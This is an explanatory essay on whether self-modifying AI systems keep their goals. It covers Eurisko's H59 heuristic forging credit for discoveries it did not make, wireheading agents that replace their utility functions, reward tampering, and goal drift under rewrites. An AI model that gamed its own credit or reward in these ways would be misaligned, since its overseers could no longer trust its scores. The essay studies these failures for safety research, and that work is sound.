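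But if a subsystem can't carry the whole goal, it can't carry every constraint either. Whether subgoals are friendly in practice depends on whether a short list of constraints protects most of what matters. Much of the discussion under the post is about this question.

One commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they work for the same restaurant. The commenter argued that a system naturally wants obedient limbs, and that the important question is whether we can build an AI that stays like a limb once it is far more powerful than its supervisors. The commenter predicted that a mind with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. One of the authors replied that the idea was about subgoals, not the subagents the commenter had described. Each subgoal would include constraints against interfering with others, the author said, so the mind would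 build batteries only in ways that didn't obstruct other plans, and would make them easy for others to use.

The commenter distinguished two ways to protect a goal. A planner can check each action against its final goal, if it has one, or it can keep to actions that rarely do harm. The commenter doubted that the second way would work alone, because such constraints tend to be either brittle or too restrictive. A strict rule to take only reversible actions would forbid cracking an egg, while a loose one could allow a clever plan that does damage. A corrigible AI can stop and ask the person in charge, but a mind made only of subgoals may not have such a person.

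Another commenter suggested replacing fixed constraints with prices, like the price of floor space in the house. A mind could charge its own subplans for everything they use up, including clean air. The author replied that hard constraints were only an illustration, and that in these terms the hope is that many different goals lead to the same division of property rights. A further commenter sketched a proof that suitable prices exist if everyone prefers more of each good and nobody's demand depends on what others have. The second condition fails for a good like a social network, which is worth joining only if others join. In such cases there may be several solutions or none. Some harms are also hard to price, such as damage to one's reputation, which depends on how a whole society reacts.

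Even good prices depend on whose needs they reflect. One commenter described a camping trip on which a friend played loud dance music in the woods at night. The others thought it harmless because no people were nearby, but the commenter worried about the sleeping squirrels and pigeons. Another pointed out that a chef's constraints do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. Counting the goals that a subgoal helps with had the same problem, because the result depended on which goals were included. Someone replying to the squirrel story conceded that the proposal still needs some specification of what to care about, but suggested that a much less precise one might be enough.

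Good planning sometimes disrupts other subgoals. A head chef may close the restaurant for a renovation, which makes every other chef's work impossible for months but helps the restaurant in the end. A rule against obstructing other subgoals would forbid the renovation, and only the final goal explains why it is worthwhile. Conflict is a harder case, and one commenter argued that subgoals stop being friendly in law enforcement and war, where success often means stopping someone else's plans. Another thought this mattered less for AI systems doing alignment research, because they face little opposition.

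Several commenters asked what a mind without a final goal would be trying to do. One pictured goals as points with arrows to whatever they serve. Without a final goal, every chain of arrows must form a loop, with the agent pursuing A to get B and B to get A. In the cake story, the baker protects the oven because the cake needs it. Without the cake, the oven matters only if enough other goals need ovens. The proposal therefore relies on strong instrumental convergence, which critics such as Gallow and Thorstad dispute.

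Another objection was that the argument fails once any agent is so powerful that nobody else's goals can constrain it. This objection would succeed if the agent respected other goals only because it needed cooperation. Wentworth and Lorell want the constraints to be part of the goals themselves, so they would not depend on a balance of power, but that requires some way to build them in.

They suggest trying to train the constraints in by having a system work with copies of itself or with other systems on many tasks in a shared environment. A version of keys and chests could test the result by adding a second agent that needs keys to open doors in the maze, then replacing it with one that needs them for something the first agent has never seen. If the first agent has learned the constraints, it should leave the spare keys where they are, but if it has only learned to collect keys, it will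 take them all.

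## What happened when Eurisko rewrote its own heuristics?

The agents in the key mazes couldn't change how the game awarded points. The heuristics in Eurisko, the program Lenat built after AM, could rewrite one another and edit the records that determined how much credit each received. Lenat conceived the project in 1976 to find the new heuristics that AM had lacked. In 1983 he reported that Eurisko had found some useful ones, and that two others had gone badly wrong.

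### Units, Worth and agendas

Eurisko stored knowledge as *units*, records with named slots. A unit could describe a set operation, a weapon, a heuristic or even a kind of slot. In one of Lenat's examples, the unit describes a spaceship weapon called the energy gun. Its *Worth* slot scored how useful energy guns are on a ship, from 0 to 1,000. The score started at 500 and fell to 100 as ships carrying these guns kept losing simulated battles. A separate slot, *MyWorth*, scored how useful the unit itself had been to the program. This score fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time comparing the gun with other weapons without useful results. The *MyCreator* slot recorded which person or heuristic had made the unit.

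The program ran in three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and each topic had its own agenda of tasks. The middle loop chose a task, such as finding prime numbers that read the same backwards. The inner loop chose heuristics and ran them on the task. Each loop ended with a review. After a task, the program checked how many heuristics had succeeded, how long they had taken, and whether the task should go back on the agenda. After a single heuristic, it recorded only details such as the time and memory used and any new units.

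Since heuristics were units too, a heuristic for varying concepts could also vary other heuristics, or itself. At first the results were terrible. Each heuristic had two slots for code, one for conditions and one for actions, and many slots held more than a page. Lenat gradually split the code among many specialised slots, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3. After that, changes produced useful heuristics much more often.

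*Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981) records the log of a run on 20 March 1981 in which the program made variants of one of its own heuristics, H1. H1 recommended making narrower versions of anything that occasionally gave valuable results but mostly gave trash. H1's own record fitted this description, so the program made five variants of it, mostly by changing randomly chosen slots. One change deleted words from H1's short description, and another altered a number in its instruction for printing messages. A third changed the line that calculated how much a new conjecture was worth, so that it used the Worth of another variant instead of H1's own.

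### How H12 led to better rules

Lenat describes one self-modification in full. The heuristic H12 had a long record of success, and another heuristic was to generalise any operation with such a record. H12 began with a quick test of whether it might be relevant to the current task, and this test required several conditions to hold at once. Eurisko replaced the AND between the conditions with OR, so that any one of them was enough, and called the result H12′.

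If three independent conditions each held on half of all tasks, H12 would pass its quick test on one task in eight and H12′ on seven in eight. But a heuristic also had to pass a fuller test before it ran, and H12′ passed that test no more often than H12. The looser version therefore added work without any benefit.

Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another banned generalising the quick test, and another banned changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were likely to be wrong or too strict, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The first and a variant of the second became permanent.

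The 1981 log contains a mechanism of this kind. A heuristic described as "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage" applies a set of "hindsight rules" to a unit whose Worth has fallen to 175 or less, then deletes the unit. The process worked for H12′ because Eurisko judged the new heuristic by how often it was relevant and how long it took to test, and H12′ did not alter those records.

### H59 and the list of discoverers

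One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it but couldn't see what was so good about it. After monitoring it, he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture with a high Worth.

A heuristic should gain credit when its discoveries turn out to be valuable. Eurisko identified which heuristic had made each discovery by reading names in a slot that any heuristic could write to. It could therefore calculate credit correctly and still reward H59, because the names were wrong.

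Suppose the program makes 100 conjectures, of which 10 are valuable. An ordinary heuristic that made 20 of the conjectures, including 2 of the valuable ones, has a success rate of 10%. H59 has discovered nothing, but its success rate is 100% because it adds its name only to conjectures that already have a high score. Dividing the credit for each conjecture among the heuristics listed would not solve the problem. If each valuable conjecture is worth one point and H59 splits each point with the heuristic that made the conjecture, H59 gets five points and the ordinary heuristic gets one.

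Lenat doesn't give H59's code or say what change produced it, but the 1981 log suggests that the change could have been small. In that version, heuristics wrote their own names into the credit records as part of their normal work. When H1 proposed a task, its code attached an instruction to credit H1 and set the task's priority to the average of H1's Worth and the concept's Worth. A task about a concept worth 500 gets a priority of 600 if the heuristic proposing it is worth 700, and about 750 if the heuristic is worth 999. False credit could therefore also have given a heuristic more influence over what the program did next.

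False credit could also spread through variants of H59. H59's record looked nearly perfect, so it would have been at least as good a candidate for the heuristic that recommended generalising H12. Any variants that also put their own names on other heuristics' discoveries would have scored well.

Eurisko generated many heuristics and favoured those with a high Worth, so it favoured anything that raised Worth, including forgery. H59 didn't need a goal or a plan for this to happen. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, because H59 raised its Worth without doing any of the work that Worth was meant to reflect. As far as Lenat reports, H59 never did anything useful, so it isn't a case of a subgoal that outlived its purpose.

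A different method of credit assignment would have exposed H59. Before adopting a rule, for example, Gratch and DeJong's COMPOSER estimated how much time it would have saved. A similar test for Eurisko would have been to run it with and without H59 and compare the conjectures. H59 contributed none, so it would have received no credit. However, testing every heuristic this way in a program with hundreds of them would require many extra runs.

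### The rule against machine-made rules

According to another heuristic, all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Lenat says it arose during a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by Eurisko. The heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated, which solved the problem.

Lenat doesn't say what evidence led to the rule, but the program's credit records could well have supported it. The creator slots made it possible to compare units written by people with those made by the program, and Lenat kept such information so that heuristics could find these patterns. Many of the machine-made heuristics were poor. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, the program considered a thousand new concepts but produced only 11 valuable new heuristics.

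The mistake was to judge each heuristic by the average of its group. If 10 out of 100 machine-made heuristics are good, deleting all 100 removes the 90 bad ones but also everything the program has learned about searching. Unlike H59, which credited itself with other heuristics' work, the good heuristics here were rated poorly because most of their group was bad.

Lenat was right to call the outcome lucky. If a program deletes 100 heuristics in random order, it will on average delete about 50 others before it reaches the one that caused the deletions. If it deletes the lowest-scoring heuristics first and that one has a high score, it may delete nearly all the others before reaching it. Omohundro expected advanced systems to be careful about changing themselves, which requires predicting what a change will do. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that Eurisko predicted how the deletions would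 affect its later work.

### Faster code that was sometimes wrong

Eurisko also modified ordinary parts of its own code. In LISP, EQ tests whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL tests whether they have the same contents, so two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ. EQ is faster, and one of Eurisko's general heuristics was to replace an operation with a faster one that could often do the same job. The program therefore replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. Lenat reports that this occasionally improved the program, but says that most of the replacements were "downright bugs".

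Saving time is generally useful, but this heuristic saved time even where the faster code gave the wrong answer. As a result, Eurisko defined a class of functions that were fast but dangerous, which Lenat considered a useful concept for programmers.

In another case, the same emphasis on speed was useful. Eurisko proposed that EQUAL try the EQ test first. To Lenat's surprise, this made EQUAL faster. It also revealed a small flaw in the version of LISP he was using, which its maintainers then fixed.

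### The protected layer

Lenat found it particularly difficult to prevent tricks like H59's. He could have added a check, but the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included the check. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

He doesn't say what this layer contained. To stop H59, it would have had to control what could write to the creator slots, for instance by letting only the protected code record which heuristic had made a unit. It would also have had to protect the Worth scores, because ordinary modifications could change them directly. In the 1981 log, the program makes a variant of a unit by changing its Worth from 300 to 26.

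A protected layer prevents heuristics from forging credit, but they can still earn it for worthless work. If the protected code overrates a trivial kind of conjecture, a heuristic that produces many such conjectures will earn high credit without altering the records. The program also can't correct a mistake in code it isn't allowed to change. Designers of self-improving systems still have to decide how much of the evaluator to prevent the system from changing.

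The restriction probably did Eurisko little harm. Lenat had represented the program's main loops as units so that it could improve its own control code, but he writes that this "has always resulted in bugs". He attributes the failures to Eurisko's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works, among other things. The program was better at changing small pieces of code when it had a record of their purpose and format.

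### The Traveller fleets and Lenat's share

Eurisko's best-known success also came from exploiting rules. In 1981 Lenat entered a national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko started with a design of about 20 large ships, much like the fleets most other players brought. After many simulated battles, it arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. This fleet won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast ships without armour.

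Many of Eurisko's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

H59 exploited the rules for assigning credit in much the same way. The loophole in Traveller helped because Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and simulated battles were a good test of that. If he had wanted to learn about real naval design, the same fleet would have failed, and he acknowledges that little of what Eurisko found would apply to real ships.

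After about every 12 hours of computing, Lenat went through Eurisko's results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%, and thought neither could have won without the other. His judgement was part of the evaluator, so the fleets can't show where Eurisko's own scoring would have led. Lenat believed the program would eventually have corrected the errors he caught, but only after wasting a great deal of time.

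### How far to trust the reports

The accounts of H59 and of the rule against machine-made rules both come from Lenat. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives a slightly different version, in which H59 looked through the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their creator slots. Johnson was a journalist who had interviewed Lenat, so this isn't independent confirmation. Lenat's accounts are somewhat more credible because researchers have less reason to invent failures than successes, but this failure also makes the program sound clever, since the heuristic, as Johnson puts it, "had learned how to cheat".

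Johnson reports some 10,000 battles of 2 to 30 minutes each, and Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing, which would allow about 8 minutes per battle. These figures are consistent, though both presumably came from Lenat. The tournament victories were public, and a games magazine printed the winning fleet of 1981. The victories show that the fleets were good, but not how much of the design was Eurisko's.

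For about forty years, outsiders couldn't check Eurisko's code. According to White_Flame in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat guarded the code, avoided technical details in the papers, and later said he had kept no copy. The blog post *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* attributes several misunderstandings among critics of AM, Lenat's earlier program, to the informal pseudocode he used to describe it.

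In November 2023, White_Flame searched for file names from Lenat's thesis on AM and found SAILDART, an archive of old Stanford computer files. Lenat's directory there contained AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller. A password had protected it until his death. White_Flame later reported that another user had run Eurisko "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, which runs the old LISP dialect on modern computers. That user's public copy of Lenat's code includes instructions for running it, but no results.

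The recovered log shows Eurisko choosing tasks, assigning credit and modifying its own heuristics. Together with the code, it makes it harder to believe that the program was little more than a battle simulator and that Lenat had done all the inventing, as a sceptic could have suspected before the recovery. But the log also partly supports the sceptic, because it shows the run breaking off after task 118 and someone editing two of the heuristics by hand.

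If Lenat described H59 accurately, it shows that a search can reward false credit even when nothing in it plans to deceive anyone. One case doesn't show how often this happens, though. Lenat presented H59 and the self-deleting rule as examples of strange bugs and didn't count the others. He also didn't say how many heuristics the program tried in those runs, and his regular weeding may have removed other cases before they could spread. A case from Eurisko also can't show how likely the problem is in a program that assigns credit differently.

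Researchers could use the recovered code to run Eurisko many times without human intervention, record every change to a creator slot, and count how often a heuristic inserts its name as the creator of a discovery it didn't make. A few runs without another H59 would be weak evidence against Lenat's account, because the program makes random choices and the surviving files may not match the version he used. A better experiment would compare many runs in which heuristics can write in the creator slots with many in which only protected code can. If the protected runs also produced more useful heuristics, that would show that false credit had been hindering the search as well as corrupting its records.

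## Can a self-modifying system preserve its goal?

A system that can predict the effects of its own rewrites, as Eurisko apparently couldn't, has reason to protect its goal. Omohundro gives the example of a system that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. Judged by the system's present goal, this change is terrible, so the system should try to prevent it.

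He expects such systems to make their goals explicit because later rewrites can accidentally damage a goal that is only implicit in an algorithm. This happened to the theorem prover from the first section, which lost its comparison with the theorem when it rewrote its credit rule to run faster. If a separate line of code had stated that credit should go to lemmas that bring the theorem closer, the program could have checked the faster rule against that line before adopting it.

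### Why would a program without a goal look for one?

Vladimir Slepnev opened *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* by quoting this argument and a prediction by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that improves itself haphazardly, with its values drifting, until it is clever enough to guarantee its own improvements and its values freeze. Slepnev asked why a program that acts semi-haphazardly wouldn't keep doing so with more computing power.

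One contributor thought Omohundro's argument was only trivially true, like "P implies P", because it assumes a system with certain properties and then shows that the system has them.

Another contributor answered that a program needs a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, and that the program is part of that world. The simplest way to model its own behaviour may well be to describe it as pursuing a goal. This could explain how a program comes to state its goal, but not why it would protect the goal. A person can notice that they eat when they are bored without resolving to keep the habit. Similarly, the theorem prover could correctly predict that it will extend well-used lemmas, but this prediction would give it no reason to reject a rewrite that changed this behaviour.

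A better answer in the thread is that an agent steers the future towards some outcome, and its own later versions are a part of the future that it can easily affect, so it will steer those too. It doesn't have to write its goal down, as long as the later versions act on a similar one. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to systems that already steer the future in this way, and Slepnev doubted that every capable program does. He suggested that people might produce a "haphazardly smart jumble of wires" by simulated evolution, or by copying and prodding small pieces of human brains. His opponent replied that every known example of general intelligence is goal-directed, and that every theory of it describes something goal-directed.

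Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent makes part of this dispute testable. One could offer a program two rewrites that save the same amount of time, one of which also removes the stated goal from its credit rule. If the program is equally likely to choose either, it isn't protecting the goal, however capable it is.

After a private discussion with another participant, Slepnev concluded that AIs with no urge to stabilise their values could also destroy humanity, so a self-improving AI built from shallow insights need not go through a freeze. He called this "probably just a minor point", since the danger remained. It matters more for drift, because without a freeze the drift may never stop by itself.

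### Three ways to value a rewrite

A program with an explicit goal can still fail to protect it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that this depends on how the program calculates the value of the future. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and also chooses the policy or utility function that it will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is again the discount rate. They compare three ways of adding up the future:

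$$V^{\text{hedonistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

$$V^{\text{ignorant}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\right]$$

$$V^{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the agent's history of actions in the world and observations up to step $k$. The agent's utility function is $u_t$ when it chooses and will be $u_{k+1}$ just after step $k$. The expectation marked "present" assumes that the agent's present policy will keep choosing its actions. The one marked "actual" uses whatever policy the agent's rewrites will have put in place at each step.

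Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the text interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Suppose it wins 60% of its games now and would win 5% after the change, because it would no longer care which moves it made. If each game is one step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a constant utility of 1 adds up to 10. Counting from the next game on, the three calculations give these values:

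| Calculation | Leave the utility function alone | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent scores future games with its future utility function, so it changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for such an agent to keep choosing the function that returns 1. The agent then has no reason to play well. In the worst case they describe, its only goal is to survive and continue its false success.

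The ignorant agent scores future games by whether it wins, but predicts them as if it would keep playing as it does now. It therefore sees no difference between keeping its utility function and replacing it. Like the maximiser with a blank utility function, it may then do whatever its tie-breaking code favours, including something that ruins its play. A designer who assumes the agent is outside the world and can't be affected by any action will typically build an ignorant agent.

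The realistic agent predicts that it will play badly after the change and counts the lost games as losses, so it leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is just as good by the original utility function, in every situation it reaches. It can still accept harmless rewrites, such as faster code that behaves the same way. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since these agents are defined as maximising the same quantity that is used to measure their performance.

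The proof is still useful because it covers ties, where the agent expects to do equally well whether or not it modifies itself. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result also holds for ignorant agents. Such agents are safe as long as they follow this rule, although they still can't tell a harmless rewrite from a ruinous one.

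None of this stops the chess agent from tampering with its reward. Its utility function is the reward that arrives through the interface, so changing the chess program to report constant victories would also score 10 by the realistic calculation. Omohundro makes a similar distinction. A chess robot that maximises the number in an internal register of games won can increase that number without playing, but this wouldn't satisfy a utility function that describes actual games. In both cases the agent preserves its utility function, and whether it plays chess depends only on how that function is defined.

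### When a goal favours its own replacement

Omohundro allows three exceptions to his rule that systems preserve their utility functions. One is a utility function that rewards a change to itself, which he considers too obscure to matter. Another is a function that takes up so much storage that the system deletes the parts it doesn't expect to need. He thinks this unlikely, but it resembles the case of the agent that deletes its rarely used skill for recovering a damaged database.

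In his third exception, a system might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the new function to a potential attacker as a deterrent. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends this to cooperation, promises, threats and blackmail. In each case, other agents must be able to observe at least part of the utility function and respond to it.

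Suppose a blackmailer demands 10 units from an AI and threatens damage worth 50. If the AI always chooses the smaller loss, it will give in, and the blackmailer knows this. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that giving in counts as a loss of 1,000, the threat becomes pointless and the blackmailer may not make it. The AI then loses nothing instead of 10 by its original utility function, so it has a reason under that function to make the change.

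This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, which assumes that the environment's responses don't depend on the agent's rewrites. A blackmailer who reads the AI's code violates that assumption. Once the AI has changed, it will judge further changes by the new function, and it may have no reason to change back when the blackmailer has gone. A series of such bargains could take a system a long way from its original goal, even though it approved each step by the goal it had at the time.

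### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, the known properties of its environment, the resources that computation uses, its utility function and its own code.

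The machine spends part of its time on the problem and the rest searching for a program that would rewrite the machine, along with a proof that running this program now leads to higher utility than leaving the machine as it is. When it finds both, it runs the program, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

If the machine leaves itself unchanged, it keeps searching, so the comparison also counts better rewrites that it might find later. Suppose one rewrite would save 5 hours but rule out another that would save 20 and take 2 more hours to find. Waiting would save 18 hours overall, so the machine can't prove that it should make the first rewrite now. According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, any rewrite the machine makes is the best available in this sense, given its axioms and its way of searching for proofs.

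Such a machine would have avoided some of Eurisko's mistakes. It could prove that making EQUAL try the faster EQ test first never changes the answer, because an object always has the same contents as itself, but it couldn't prove that replacing EQUAL with EQ is safe in code that compares separate copies of a list. In the investment example with 100 hours, it couldn't prove that investing beyond hour 40 would help, because further investment reduces the final output.

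Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code from changes, but a Gödel machine can modify all of its own software. Only a proof requirement protects its utility function. The machine can rewrite that function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the current one, as stated in a later paper by Schmidhuber that *Model-based Utility Functions* quotes.

However, the proof shows only what follows from the axioms. If the axioms define utility as the reward that arrives through a sensor, and the machine proves that feeding signals straight into the sensor yields more reward, it will rewrite itself to do that. If the axioms describe the hardware incorrectly, the machine can make a harmful change even if its proof is valid.

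Useful proofs may also be very rare. Whether a new heuristic will help a theorem prover depends on which theorems people ask it to prove next year, and that usually can't be derived from its axioms. A Gödel machine could keep its goal mainly because it hardly ever finds a change it is allowed to make. More recent systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their changes on sample tasks instead of requiring a proof.

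### The Löbian obstacle

Another difficulty arises when a program that relies on proofs wants to build a successor that relies on them too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose program A acts only when it has proved, from a set of axioms T, that the action serves its goal. It considers replacing itself with program B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms. A can't examine all of B's future actions in advance, so it tries to argue in general terms:

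1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action that B takes will serve the goal.

To act on this argument, A has to prove step 2 from T. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out for any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic. For any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T already proves S. If T could prove this claim for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including "erasing the hard disk serves the goal", and its proofs would be worthless as a guide to action.

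The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which states "if T proves L, then S is true". Suppose that T can prove the claim of trust for S. If T proves L, then T can also verify that it has proved L. Combining this with what L states, T proves S, and by the claim of trust S is true. So if T proves L, then S is true. This is what L states, so we have proved L from T's axioms. Since T proves L, it follows that S is true, even though the argument used no evidence about S.

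A program can trust a successor that uses a weaker set of axioms, because a stronger set can prove that a weaker one is reliable. That successor's own successor then needs even weaker axioms. A program that starts ten levels above the weakest useful axioms could be replaced this way only ten times, and each replacement could prove less than the program before it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call agents *tiling* if they approve successors much like themselves, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. They found technical ways around the obstacle in some settings, but left open what rule a self-modifying agent should use when it reasons with probabilities.

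The obstacle doesn't affect every rewrite. A program that speeds up EQUAL has to prove only that the new code returns the same answers, which doesn't require general trust in T. A designer could also keep the proof checker fixed so that the program never has to verify a new one, but then the program can't improve that part of itself.

People trust one another's reasoning without any such proof, and a program could likewise test a successor and accept it if it seems reliable enough. But the risk of losing the goal grows with each rewrite. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of leaving the goal intact, independently of the others, the goal has a 99% chance of surviving ten rewrites but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

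### How small errors can grow

Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes perfect planning. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent's initial choice can be slightly worse than the best one, by up to $\varepsilon$ units of discounted utility. They proved that the expected loss from step $t$ onwards, compared with keeping the original policy, can be as large as about

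$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The formula follows from the discounting. A loss of $\delta$ units at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when the agent chooses at step 1. An agent that can overlook a loss of $\varepsilon$ units now can therefore overlook a much larger loss later, up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any agent could earn from that point.

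Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so the initial error is at most a thousandth of the 10 units available. The possible loss grows to about 0.08 units by step 21, 0.7 by step 41 and all 10 by step 67. Measured at step 1, a rewrite that will make the agent useless from step 67 onwards reduces the total by less than 0.01 units, so the agent may accept it. Once the rewrite takes effect, it replaces the old policy, which would have detected the damage.

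Tětek and colleagues found no such growth when the agent plans perfectly but has somewhat inaccurate knowledge. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, that error does not grow, and the agent can lose up to 0.2 units in this example, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. Errors in its beliefs about the world, or in how strongly it discounts the future, also cause losses within a fixed limit.

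These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do this badly. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. The growth also depends on discounting. A designer who doesn't much care what happens at step 67 loses little. But many designers discount the future only because long-range planning takes too much computation, and they would care about the result.

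An agent that knew about its own errors might be more reluctant to rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying this but note that, in their model, the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note in the tradition of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, has a milder result, in which an agent's error in predicting its own later best choice adds to the final error without growing along the way. This prediction error remains an obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

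### Undoing changes that don't pay

A program can also make changes without proving anything and reverse the ones that turn out badly. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a way to do this. Before each change, the program saves the parts it will overwrite. From time to time it runs a check, the *success-story algorithm*, which compares the rate of reward since recent changes with the rate over longer periods. If a change hasn't been followed by faster reward, the algorithm restores the saved parts.

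Suppose a program has earned 6 units of reward by time 60. It runs a check, which stores a marker with the time and the total, and then changes its own code. By time 100 the total is 14, so the program has earned 8 units in the 40 steps since the change. That is 0.20 per step, compared with 0.14 over its whole run, so the algorithm keeps the change and stores a second marker.

At time 200 the total reward is only 18 units. The program has earned 0.04 units per step since time 100, which is less than the rate since time 60, so the algorithm removes the second marker and would undo any changes made after it. It then rechecks the original change. The program has earned 12 units in the 140 steps since time 60, or about 0.086 per step, and 18 units in 200 steps over its whole life, or 0.09 per step. Because the rate since the change is now lower than the lifetime rate, the algorithm undoes the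 change.

If $R(t)$ is the total reward by time $t$, and $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n$ are the times of the markers still in place before the algorithm adds a new one, every check ensures that

$$\frac{R(t)}{t}<\frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1}<\frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2}<\cdots<\frac{R(t)-R(t_n)}{t-t_n}.$$

Each rate is measured up to the present, so an early change also gets credit for later improvements that it made possible. This is useful in a program that changes how it learns, because better learning may bring no immediate reward. The same concern has come up with recent coding agents that edit their own code. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score on coding tests and its potential for further self-improvement. They propose a measure inspired by the clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

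The algorithm can't determine whether a change caused the reward that followed it. In the example, the tasks may simply have become harder at time 100. If the old code would have earned 0.02 units per step on the harder tasks, the change was doubling the program's reward when the algorithm undid it. The algorithm may also keep a useless change because the tasks became easier. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the program has to evaluate each change from a single experience, since it runs only once. To do better, it would need a copy that kept running the old code, like the test with and without H59 that might have exposed the heuristic in Eurisko.

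The program learns when to run the checks, because no general rule can predict how long a reward will take to arrive. The risk is that a change that happens to postpone the next check also postpones its own removal. The algorithm also counts only the reward received, so a change that let the program raise its own reward would start a large and lasting acceleration in reward and survive repeated checks.

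### Goals about goals

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving a system *metagoals*, or goals about how its other goals may change. Some metagoals are meant to keep those goals nearly constant, and others to let them change at a moderate pace. Goertzel prefers this to protecting part of the code, as Lenat did, or having one AI guard another. He expects an advanced system to get around its fixed parts by adapting the changeable ones, or to persuade people to alter the parts it can't.

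For stability, Goertzel relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose a rule always brings any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Applying the rule repeatedly leads from every starting point toward the same final point, which the rule leaves unchanged. He applies the theorem to probability distributions over the states of the whole system, but a single number is enough to show how it works.

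Suppose a system's goal gives some weight to accuracy, from 0 to 1, and each rewrite halves the weight and adds 0.3. Starting from 1, the weight becomes 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65. Starting from 0, it becomes 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525. Both sequences approach 0.6, which is stable because another rewrite leaves it unchanged. But a designer who chose a weight of 0.9 also ends up near 0.6, because the stable weight depends only on the rewriting rule. This kind of stability preserves the designer's goal only if the rule keeps referring back to that goal.

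Moderate change has a different weakness, which is that small changes can add up. If each rewrite can move the weight by at most 0.01, it can still go from 1 to 0 in 100 rewrites. In Goertzel's most flexible version, the system can also gradually revise how it measures the size of a change, so a step that would once have counted as drastic could later count as small.

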